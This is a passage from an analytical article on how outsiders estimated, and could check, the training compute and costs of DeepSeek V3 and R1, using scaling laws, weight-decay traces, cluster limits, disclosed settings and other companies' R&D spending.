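The estimate is within about 5% of DeepSeek's figure, but only by luck. The published losses are rounded to three decimal places, so the difference of 0.002 in the first step could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003. Over that range, the estimate for V3 goes from about 4 trillion tokens to about 450 trillion. Ordinary variation between runs adds more uncertainty. DeepSeek's report lists the small test model twice, with the same size and number of tokens, and the two losses also differ by 0.002.

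Longer test runs would narrow the range, but the other problems would remain. The calculation assumes that each doubling of tokens lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, but the gains shrink as the loss nears its minimum, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The calculation also assumes that the test models were trained on the same mix of text as V3. A corpus that resembled the Pile more closely would lower the loss without any additional tokens.

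V3's unusual design adds to the uncertainty. DeepSeek replaced the standard method of spreading tokens evenly among the experts with its own, which reduced the loss from 0.656 to 0.652 in the large test model. At the rate from the first step, training on about 15% more tokens would give the same reduction. An outsider would need a similar correction for every other novelty in the design, and would have to rely on test results from DeepSeek, whose honesty is in question.

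*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a simpler check, applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter to V3's 671 billion parameters. This gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported number. But the rule recommends how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, and companies often depart from it. It also comes from work on dense models, so it doesn't specify whether to count V3's total or active parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives 740 billion tokens, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported.

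### Later models of similar design

If the V3 recipe needed much more compute than DeepSeek reported, other companies should have had trouble repeating it. But Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported competitive results with Kimi K2, a model released in July 2025 with a design closely based on V3's. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which by the usual rule comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3.

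This makes it more believable that DeepSeek's figures were achievable in 2024 and 2025. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek actually achieved them, because Moonshot could learn from V3's published design and training methods. Moonshot's token count is also self-reported.

Estimates for newer models have the same limitation. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimated how many chips the developers of five recent Chinese models had used. It divided each model's training compute by an assumed chip speed, at 35% utilisation, and an assumed run length, usually two to three months. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it estimated 2,000 to 2,500 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. For V3, it estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek declared. This agreement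 does not independently confirm the reported token count, because the calculation starts from it. If the real count had been double, the same method would have given twice as many chips.

Some developers have stopped giving a token count. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found no total for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 or for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. *Limite 1B* (2026) compared the training compute of Limite, a small model, with that of other recent models, using figures from public reports and model cards for the others. For Qwen3.5, it had to assume the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba had reported for the older Qwen3. Nearly two years after V3's release, researchers still had no way to measure a competitor's token count themselves.

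### Do the weights record how long training lasted?

The most promising place to look is in weights that were never adjusted by learning from the training text. Many developers, including DeepSeek, use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a tiny fraction at every training step. In most weights, the changes from learning hide this shrinkage. But the input table has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and if a token never occurs in the training text, its row only shrinks.

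Two papers from 2026 confirm the effect in small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared certain rows near the start and at the end of training in 160-million-parameter models and found that they differed only by a scaling factor, which it attributes to weight decay. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* describes how the AI model Astra reversed the shrinkage through all 392 training steps of a small network.

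DeepSeek published the settings needed to calculate the effect for V3. In the main stage of training, each step would multiply an untouched weight by:

1 − 0.1 × 0.00022 = 0.999978

Over the full schedule of about 240,000 steps, such a weight would shrink to about 1% of its starting value. If every stage had lasted twice as long, it would have shrunk to about 0.01%. DeepSeek also reported the typical size of the starting values, so outsiders could easily tell the two cases apart if V3 has untouched rows and DeepSeek applied weight decay to them.

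Even then, the shrinkage alone would not give a token count, because it depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, and converting steps into tokens requires knowing how much text each step used. For that, outsiders again have only DeepSeek's report. The test would still be worth doing, because a false schedule would have to match a quantity that anyone could measure. No one appears to have published an estimate of V3's training length based on its weights, so the likely error of such an estimate is unknown.

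The other methods published in 2026 estimate the makeup of the training data rather than its size. Zhang and colleagues used the size of a token's row to estimate how often the token had occurred in training. They checked the results for two models against counts from public text. The estimates were within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B and within about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but the method was less reliable on two other models. It gives only a token's share of the training text, which would be the same after 15 trillion tokens as after 30 trillion. *WARP* (2026) presents a way to recover the mix of subjects in the training data and reports results for two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2-Small.

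The overall size of the weights is also an unreliable measure of how long a model was trained. *Diffract* (2026) tracked language models through pre-training and found that the size of their weight matrices peaked at around 100 billion tokens and then fell, so the same size can occur at two different points in training.

### How much could the declared cluster have done?

The calendar sets a limit that doesn't depend on the weights. V3 builds on the design of V2, and Aussie AI, a website with a bibliography of AI research, dates the first version of the V2 paper to 7 May 2024. DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December, 233 days later. In that time the declared cluster could supply:

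2,048 chips × 24 hours × 233 days ≈ 11.5 million GPU hours

That is about four times the 2.788 million hours DeepSeek reported. The true limit for a single run on this cluster is lower, because in those months DeepSeek also had to test V3's new features before committing to them, and to train the early R1 model whose outputs it used in V3's post-training.

However, the limit holds only if DeepSeek had no other suitable chips, and it rises in proportion to the number of chips. SemiAnalysis clearly believed that DeepSeek had many more than 2,048 chips, because it thought the company had spent at least $500 million on hardware. Divided among 2,048 chips, that would be more than $240,000 each, many times what such a chip cost.

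Some of this capacity could have gone into training that left no trace in V3. When a long run goes wrong, such as when the loss suddenly jumps, engineers often resume from a saved copy of the model. The abandoned steps use GPU hours, but the final weights depend only on the steps the engineers kept. Outsiders could not detect the abandoned steps from an untouched row either, because returning to a saved copy also restores the row's earlier, less shrunken values. If DeepSeek had abandoned a full-size attempt after 5 trillion tokens and started again, it would have used another 900,000 GPU hours and ended up with weights that looked no different.

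If DeepSeek's statement that it performed no rollbacks is true, the run that produced V3 included no repeated work of this kind. The statement may not cover an abandoned first attempt, however. The cost table excludes earlier research, so the company could have counted such an attempt as research without contradicting its report.

### How large an understatement could have gone unnoticed?

The following table shows what longer runs would have required at the reported speed of DeepSeek's chips.

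| Pre-training tokens | GPU hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion (reported) | 2.7 million | 54 | $5.3 million |
| 29.6 trillion (double) | 5.3 million | 108 | $10.7 million |
| 44.4 trillion (triple) | 8.0 million | 163 | $16.0 million |
| 59.2 trillion (quadruple) | 10.7 million | 217 | $21.3 million |

A run of twice the reported length could easily have gone unnoticed. It would have taken less than half of the time between V2 and V3, and outsiders could not have detected it from V3's test scores or loss. A run of three times the length could also have fit, but it would have left the cluster only 70 days for everything else, so DeepSeek would probably have needed other chips for its experiments. A run of four times the length would have left only 16 days. Anything larger would have required chips that DeepSeek did not declare.

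These are limits on what DeepSeek could have hidden, and there is no positive evidence that it hid anything. The similar figures for Kimi K2 are modest evidence that DeepSeek's report is accurate. Even a run four times as long as reported would have used only about a third of the GPU hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

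## How close did outsiders come to R1's training cost before it was disclosed?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described the reinforcement learning but did not disclose its cost, GPU hours or number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3's base model into R1 cost about $1 million. In September DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000.

If DeepSeek's figure is right, the cost estimate was 3.4 times too high, which is respectable for a cost nobody had disclosed. The estimate of the computation behind it was 30 to 100 times too high, but a second error, in the opposite direction, offset most of that error in the dollar figure.

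### How the training loop works

R1-Zero, the first of the two models in R1's training, learned by repeating four steps.

1. Software picks a batch of questions with answers that a computer can check.
2. The model writes several answers to each question, one token at a time.
3. Software scores every answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers that beat the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

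The fourth step uses a simple formula:

advantage = (score − average score for the question) / standard deviation of those scores

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (This example leaves out DeepSeek's reward for following a set format.) If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same score and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right.

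DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimisation. A common alternative trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the scores. DeepSeek's method compares answers to the same question instead, so it doesn't need the second model, which saves memory and computation.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI calculated the compute of this first phase by multiplying the amount of text the model wrote by the arithmetic needed for each token:

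compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The 8 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Writing a token normally takes 2, but V3's attention design needs a lot of arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimated that this doubles the number to 4 for answers of about 4,000 tokens. Learning from the answer takes another 4 per token. The full formula also has a term for training on the same answers more than once, which is zero here because Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used each answer once.

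Epoch AI took two of the inputs from graphs in DeepSeek's January paper, which showed about 8,000 steps and an average answer of around 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions or answers per step. For these, Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each, from DeepSeek's earlier work on a mathematics model. The calculation then goes:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 ≈ 524 million answers

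524 million × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI gave the result as 6.1 × 10²³, and the difference is due to rounding. This is a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. To convert it to dollars, Epoch AI assumed the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. At that speed, 343 trillion operations a second, the work takes about 494,000 GPU hours, or $990,000 at $2 an hour.

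Epoch AI warned that batch size was the biggest source of uncertainty. It thought DeepSeek could plausibly have used 512 questions per step, which would have halved the estimate.

### Two cross-checks that shared the same inputs

One of Epoch AI's two checks on its $1 million estimate used the price DeepSeek charged customers for text generated by V3, on the reasoning that generating text should cost a company no more than it charges. At the original price of $1.10 per million tokens, 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million. At the discounted price of $0.30, they would cost $600,000, and adding the cost of updating the weights brings that roughly in line with the estimate.

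The other check was whether training would have taken too long. A model generates an answer one token at a time, so adding chips does not make a single answer arrive much sooner. Training for 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens each would require generating 32 million tokens in sequence. At about 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, this would take seven to eight days. Epoch AI concluded that time was not a serious constraint. It also calculated that reinforcement learning would cost as much as pre-training only if the chips ran at about a fifth of their pre-training efficiency, which it considered unrealistic.

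Neither of these checks could have revealed a wrong batch size, though both looked like independent support. The price check started from the same 2 trillion tokens as the main estimate. The time check did not use the batch size at all, and it assumed that DeepSeek generated a new set of answers for every step.

### The settings DeepSeek disclosed

The expanded version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the missing settings for R1-Zero.

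| Input | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's later figure | Assumption divided by later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |

Epoch AI was right that batch size was the weakest input to its estimate, but the error was far larger than the factor of two it had in mind. It assumed 65,536 answers per step, which was 128 times the real number of 512.

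The mistake may have come from different uses of the term "training batch size." In the expanded paper, DeepSeek uses it for the number of answers in a step, 32 × 16 = 512. If the 1,024 in its earlier work also counted answers, multiplying it by 64 counted the repeated answers twice.

The average length of an answer is less certain, because DeepSeek shows it only as a curve on a graph. It was probably more than 4,000 tokens over the whole run. DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and answers became much longer for the remaining 2,200 steps. The 800,000 or so examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1 had an average length of 5,355 tokens, which serves as a rough substitute. With that length, the calculation becomes:

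10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.32 million answers

5.32 million × 5,355 ≈ 28.5 billion tokens

28.5 billion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI's compute estimate was about 70 times as large. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the estimate was nearly 100 times too high, and if they averaged 8,000, nearly 50 times. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated only 211 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed.

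The formula also slightly underestimates the computation. DeepSeek generated answers with one set of software and updated the weights with another, so the training software had to process each answer again before learning from it. A reference copy of the model, used to keep the weights from drifting too far, also had to process each answer. Each pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 8 to 12. With this correction and answers of 8,000 tokens, the overestimate falls to a factor of about 30.

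### Why the dollar estimate was closer

DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, or 364 million GPU seconds. Dividing 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by that time gives about 23 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with an average of 343 trillion for the same kind of chip in pre-training. R1-Zero's training therefore ran at about a fifteenth of the speed Epoch AI had assumed, or just over 1% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

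Epoch AI's two errors partly cancelled out. It overestimated the amount of computation by a factor of 72.3, which raised its cost estimate, and the speed of that computation by a factor of 14.8, which lowered it. As a result, its estimate of $990,000 was 4.9 times the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. Both figures assume a price of $2 per GPU hour, so the price doesn't explain the gap.

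| Tokens assumed | Speed assumed (trillion operations a second per chip) | Cost of R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion (Epoch AI) | 343 (pre-training) | $990,000 |
| 28.5 billion (from later settings) | 343 (pre-training) | $14,000 |
| 2.1 trillion (Epoch AI) | 23 (from reported hours) | $15 million |
| 28.5 billion (from later settings) | 23 (from reported hours) | $202,000 |

Correcting either error alone would have made the estimate worse. Someone who read the 1,024 as a number of answers would have calculated 33 billion tokens, which is close to the real number, but a cost of only $16,000.

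The slow speed also explains why the price check was misleading. At 28.5 billion tokens, R1-Zero's training cost about $7 per million tokens, more than six times what DeepSeek originally charged for V3's output. Part of that paid for updating the weights, but most probably went on generating text much less efficiently than a busy commercial service would.

### Where the time went

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Each of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed about 30,000 tokens in every step of V3's pre-training. During generation, the model has to finish each token of an answer before starting the next. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's answers in rounds of 8,192, or 16 for each of its 512 chips, so each chip worked on average on no more than 16 tokens at a time, and on fewer as the shorter answers finished.

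The longest answers probably account for much of the delay. Each round supplied enough answers for 16 training steps, so the 10,400 steps needed 650 rounds. If at least one answer in every round ran to the maximum length, and the model wrote it at 50 tokens a second, generation would have taken:

512.5 rounds × 32,768 tokens / 50 ≈ 93 hours

137.5 rounds × 65,536 tokens / 50 ≈ 50 hours

Together that is 143 of the 198 hours DeepSeek reported, or about 13 minutes of an average 18-minute round. At pre-training speed, the chips would have needed little more than a minute per round to process the finished answers and update the weights. Some of the remaining time would have gone to moving models in and out of the chips' memory, which DeepSeek did after each phase of a round.

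The 143-hour estimate could be too high, because the longest answers may have stopped well short of the limit early in training, and DeepSeek predicted several tokens ahead to finish long answers sooner. But the calculation makes 198 hours believable for a run that needed so little arithmetic.

Epoch AI's time check came close to the real duration. It gave seven to eight days, and R1-Zero took just over eight. This was partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed too many rounds and multiplied them by the average length of an answer, when the longest answer was what mattered. It also didn't know the number of chips. It assumed the 2,048 that DeepSeek had used for V3, four times the real number, which accounts for most of the error in its dollar estimate. With the correct 512 chips, its assumption of 32 million tokens at 50 a second gives about 91,000 GPU hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure.

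Reinforcement learning is therefore harder to estimate from outside than pre-training. For V3, DeepSeek had published the number of tokens, and the efficiency of large pre-training runs varies within a fairly narrow range. R1-Zero ran far below that range, and several of the other inputs were guesses. An estimate based on time is likely to work better than one based on arithmetic:

GPU hours ≈ rounds × hours per round × chips

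In January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek could have used this reliably, because the company had not disclosed the number of rounds or the number of chips.

### The rest of R1's training

Epoch AI considered doubling its $1 million estimate to allow for the later training of R1 itself. It didn't because it was unsure of both the batch size and the length of the second phase, and thought $1 million was about equally likely to be too high or too low. Doubling the estimate would have made it less accurate. R1's own training took 41,000 GPU hours, well under half of what R1-Zero took, and $2 million would have been nearly seven times the disclosed total.

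Epoch AI treated the cost of fine-tuning as negligible, and DeepSeek's later figures support this. Epoch AI had assumed 6.4 billion tokens of examples, and the real number was 4.3 billion. Training on them two or three times would take around 1,600 to 2,300 GPU hours at pre-training speed. Here too, generating the text took more chip time than training on it, at 5,000 GPU hours, because the model had to write several answers to each reasoning question and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones.

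Outsiders still cannot repeat the calculation for R1 itself. DeepSeek disclosed that the last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, but gave no number for the round before it.

The error made little difference to the public argument over whether R1 could have cost about $6 million. Epoch AI estimated $5.3 million for pre-training and $1 million for R1, a total of $6.3 million, while DeepSeek's tables give $5.6 million for the same stages. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning had cost much less than pre-training, was correct.

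### What peer review did for the cost figure

This comparison assumes DeepSeek's disclosure is correct, but the disclosure is the company's own statement. Its publication in *Nature* could make it seem more thoroughly checked than it was.

Peer review helped bring the figure out. heise online's news story *DeepSeek-R1* reported that DeepSeek supplied the cost and hardware details as part of *Nature*'s review. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the number of steps, questions and answers in its methods section, but the GPU hours and dollars are only in the supplement, which *Nature* published "in the format provided by the authors and unedited". That label means only that *Nature* did not edit the supplement, so the reviewers may well have read the cost section.

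According to Scientific American, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to the reviewers and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The reviewers also asked whether the model had been trained on OpenAI's outputs. Scientific American did not mention any check of the GPU hours. Reviewers could compare the hours with the number of chips and the settings, but they would have needed records from DeepSeek's cluster to confirm that the chips had run for 198 hours. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. Other teams can test a published method or a released model, but running the method again would show only their own costs.

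The paper still contained an inconsistency after peer review. DeepSeek reports in the paper that R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps made 1.6 passes through the training questions. At 32 questions per step, that implies 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only 80,000 to 88,000 reasoning questions, depending on whether the count includes 8,000 bug-fixing problems. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than it describes, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If the number of questions per step is wrong, R1-Zero generated fewer than half as many answers as the calculation above assumes, and its chips ran even less efficiently.

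*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, describes a critical commentary on the R1 study that the researcher wrote for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The commentary questioned the study's claims of cost-efficiency and its peer review, and recommended independent auditing. The researcher's most specific complaints were about the undisclosed sources of the training data, not the GPU hours. An audit would still provide evidence about the cost from outside DeepSeek, which the peer review lacked.

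## How much was spent before the final run?

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only V3's final run, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about earlier experiments from the weights. Two companies could publish identical weights after spending very different sums if one chose a good design at the first attempt and the other tried a hundred. Outsiders therefore had to estimate DeepSeek's research spending from its papers, its hardware, other companies' accounts and, from 2026, press reports about its finances.

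### What the cost table leaves out

DeepSeek described some of the excluded experiments itself. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the team tested two new features, the prediction of an extra token and the new way of balancing the experts, by training models with and without each one. It did this at two sizes, which makes eight runs. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

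4 runs × 6 × 2.4 billion × 1.33 trillion ≈ 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP

2 runs × 6 × 20.9 billion × 540 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

2 runs × 6 × 20.9 billion × 578 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Together, the eight runs used about 11% as much compute as V3's pre-training. At the same chip speed, they would have taken about 290,000 GPU hours, which would cost $580,000 at $2 an hour. The full cost of experiments must be higher, because DeepSeek also compared 8-bit with 16-bit training and tried other variations on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Companies also rarely publish failed experiments.

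V3 also inherited much from earlier DeepSeek models. Its attention design and arrangement of experts come from V2, and its reinforcement learning method comes from DeepSeek's mathematics model. The practice of training on some passages with the middle moved to the end comes from its coding model. SemiAnalysis wrote that the attention design alone took a team several months, plus GPU hours for testing. DeepSeek could reasonably count this earlier work as part of the cost of V2, which was a product in its own right. But a company starting from nothing would have had to do similar work or learn the methods from DeepSeek's papers.

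The table also leaves out staff pay. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the American research institute Ai2, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report. He thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. At that rate, wages for the two months of the final run would come to $1.7 million, nearly a third of the computing bill. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and repeated an allegation that the company offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

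### R1's outputs in V3's training

V3's cost is hard to separate from the cost of other DeepSeek models because those models generated its post-training data. DeepSeek first used an internal R1 model to answer reasoning questions, but the answers, though accurate, were too long and badly formatted. So for each subject, such as mathematics or programming, the team trained a separate model by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After hundreds of steps, this model had learned to check its work as R1 did. It then generated answers, and DeepSeek kept the good ones to train V3. For creative writing and simple questions, the older model V2.5 wrote the answers and people checked them. The finished dataset had 1.5 million examples.

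The cost table lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training. That is more than enough to fine-tune V3 on the finished examples, since two passes would take about 540 GPU hours at pre-training speed if the examples averaged 1,000 tokens. But the 5,000 hours probably don't include preparing those examples, for which DeepSeek trained several models, each specialized in one subject. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 10 GPU hours per step. At that rate, training one of these models for 300 steps would take about 3,000 hours. For R1, creating the roughly 800,000 examples alone took 5,000 GPU hours.

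Lambert gave the internal R1 model, which he called R1-lite, as an example of something the reported cost leaves out. If it took as many GPU hours as the released R1, including it would add 5% to V3's total. When DeepSeek tested training data made with an R1 model on V2.5, the score on a set of competition math problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the score on a programming test rose from 31.1 to 37.4.

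Accountants would call the expense of the early R1 model a joint cost, because it served more than one product. DeepSeek could assign it to V3, to the later R1 or to general research, and the choice would affect which model looked cheap. Charging the full amount to both models would count it twice. A company's total spending for a year avoids this problem, but DeepSeek had not published that figure.

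### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that had created and financed it. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, which raises the question of export restrictions, covered in the next section. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. SemiAnalysis put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million.

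Readers could do little to check these numbers. SemiAnalysis introduced the chip counts with "we believe" and referred to a model of the chip market that it sells to subscribers. The free part of the article cites no invoices, suppliers or data centres. It does mention DeepSeek job advertisements that offered unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. These are better evidence because anyone could look them up, although companies have reason to exaggerate when recruiting.

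The figure of 50,000 also changed meaning as people repeated it. Lambert attributed an estimate of 50,000 "A100 equivalent" GPUs to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, and one of 20,000 to the newsletter ChinaTalk. SemiAnalysis complained that others had reported its estimate of 50,000 Hoppers as 50,000 H100s. Based on Nvidia's peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, 50,000 A100s equal about 16,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis's mixed fleet would equal about 24,500 H100s if the unspecified Hoppers were all H20s.

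One of SemiAnalysis's arguments was that DeepSeek had left the compute out of the R1 paper because the number would reveal more GPUs than the company had suggested. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, a quarter as many as it used for V3. If the disclosure is accurate, R1's training gives no reason to think that DeepSeek had a larger fleet, though it doesn't show that the fleet was small.

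### Comparing the hardware with one training run

SemiAnalysis added to the confusion by giving two sums for hardware. It was confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and it estimated $1.6 billion for complete servers. These sums are about 90 and 290 times $5.576 million, and either ratio could seem to show that DeepSeek had badly understated its costs.

Neither ratio means much, since V3's final run used a small part of the fleet for two months. A fair comparison needs a cost per hour. Suppose that SemiAnalysis's totals cover 50,000 chips over four years of continuous use:

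($1.6 billion + $944 million) / (50,000 chips × 4 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.45 per GPU hour

At this rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU hours would cost about $4 million, less than the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported. Real clusters are sometimes idle, which raises the cost of each hour of useful work. That cost would reach DeepSeek's price of $2 if the chips were busy 73% of the time. The rate is only approximate because it averages H20s with more expensive chips. But SemiAnalysis's figures, which people often quoted against DeepSeek, are consistent with DeepSeek's reported cost for one run.

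The $1.6 billion works out at $32,000 per chip, including servers, so buying the 2,048 GPUs in V3's cluster would have cost about $66 million before training could start. A company could avoid this upfront expense by renting, if it could find a cluster that large with fast enough connections.

Before V3 came out, DeepSeek's engineers wrote in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) that two years of cloud rental could cost as much as buying a whole cluster. DeepSeek's later price of $2 an hour is consistent with this, since renting one GPU for two years at that price costs about $35,000, close to the $32,000 purchase cost per GPU implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

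### The A100 cluster

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* provides the most solid public evidence about the hardware behind DeepSeek's experiments. It describes an older cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021 for its own research, two years before it set up DeepSeek as a separate company. An and colleagues reported that the cluster had 10,000 A100 GPUs in about 1,250 servers, with nearly 200 more servers for storage.

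Nvidia sold a standard A100 server, the DGX, in which fast links join all eight GPUs. High-Flyer used a cheaper card version of the chip, which ran at about 83% of the speed of a GPU in a DGX. Its network was also simpler, with 122 switches compared with 1,320 for a DGX cluster of the same size. The paper gives costs only in relative units, in which the whole cluster cost 11,600 and the DGX version 23,000. An estimate based on Nvidia's standard prices could therefore have been nearly twice the cluster's actual cost.

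The cluster was very large for research. The engineers measured 220 trillion operations a second per GPU in matrix multiplication. Even at a third of that speed, 10,000 GPUs would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, seven times the compute of V3's pre-training. The A100 lacks the kind of 8-bit mode DeepSeek used for V3, but it is suited to small experiments such as those the R1 team ran on it.

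DeepSeek's engineers also wrote that they needed "at least tens of thousands of GPUs" because researchers often train several models at the same time. Their paper, published four months before V3, gave outsiders reason to doubt that the 2,048 H800s were the company's entire computing capacity.

Outsiders don't know how much of the A100 cluster's time went into V3. High-Flyer had bought the cluster to develop trading models, and DeepSeek had other models to train. The paper shows how much the company could have spent on research, but the company may have spent far less.

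### Lambert's estimate

Lambert estimated, from his knowledge of how such teams work, that the experiments for V3's pre-training had probably used two to four times the compute in DeepSeek's table. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU hours, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. Including the final run, the total would be $17 million to $28 million.

Lambert reasoned that developers test ideas on small models and train at full size only when they are fairly sure of the result. This can mean thousands of runs with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each on between 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and a trillion tokens in total. At V3's chip speed, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 100 GPU hours, and one with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes 34,000. A thousand of the small runs would use less than 4% of the GPU hours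 of V3's final run. Lambert's range would cover between 160 and 330 of the large ones, so the total depends mostly on how often DeepSeek tested ideas at the upper end.

Lambert's own work gave him a reason to expect many runs. For Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. But fine-tuning takes little compute, so this is better evidence of the number of attempts than of their share of the compute. Lambert did not derive the factor of two to four from any data on DeepSeek.

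Lambert also estimated that running the company for a year cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. He put computing alone, before electricity, at no less than hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought that electricity and staff could each add more than $10 million. He acknowledged that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its GPUs, and that he knew little about business costs in China.

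### Ratios from other companies

Two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents gave how much they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI published the work in a newsletter that presents its authors' views, not those of the whole organisation.

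For most of the released models, Denain and Wu took the training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

They assumed H800s at $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training. They drew values at random from these ranges 50,000 times to show how far the result could vary. They matched each period of spending with the models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for research before they release a model.

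With mid-range values of 23% utilisation and $2.12 an hour, the conversion puts V3's pre-training at about $5.6 million, close to DeepSeek's figure of $5.3 million.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are less exact than they look. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the research spending still includes work on video. The published numbers also don't fit together well. Denain and Wu gave $18 million as the middle estimate for Hailuo 02 and called it about 40% of MiniMax's training total, which implies a total of $45 million,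 or 32% of research spending.

Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its documents count payments for outside computing services but leave out the equipment it owns. For reinforcement learning, the paper gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. R1-Zero ran at just over 2% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the appendix's range but below the main text's.

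Dividing V3's 2.788 million GPU hours by each share gives an illustrative figure for its research compute, with the final run included.

| Assumption | Final run's share | Research compute (GPU hours) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, low | 33% | 8.4 million | $17 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 12.3 million | $25 million |
| Lambert, high | 20% | 13.9 million | $28 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22.7 million | $45 million |
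| OpenAI | 9.6% | 29.0 million | $58 million |
| MiniMax without video, lowest | 6.4% | 43.6 million | $87 million |

If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the computing for V3 cost between $17 million and $87 million, or 3 to 16 times the reported figure. The cluster of 2,048 H800s could have supplied the lowest amount of computing in less than six months, but the highest would have taken it almost two and a half years, so DeepSeek would have needed other chips.

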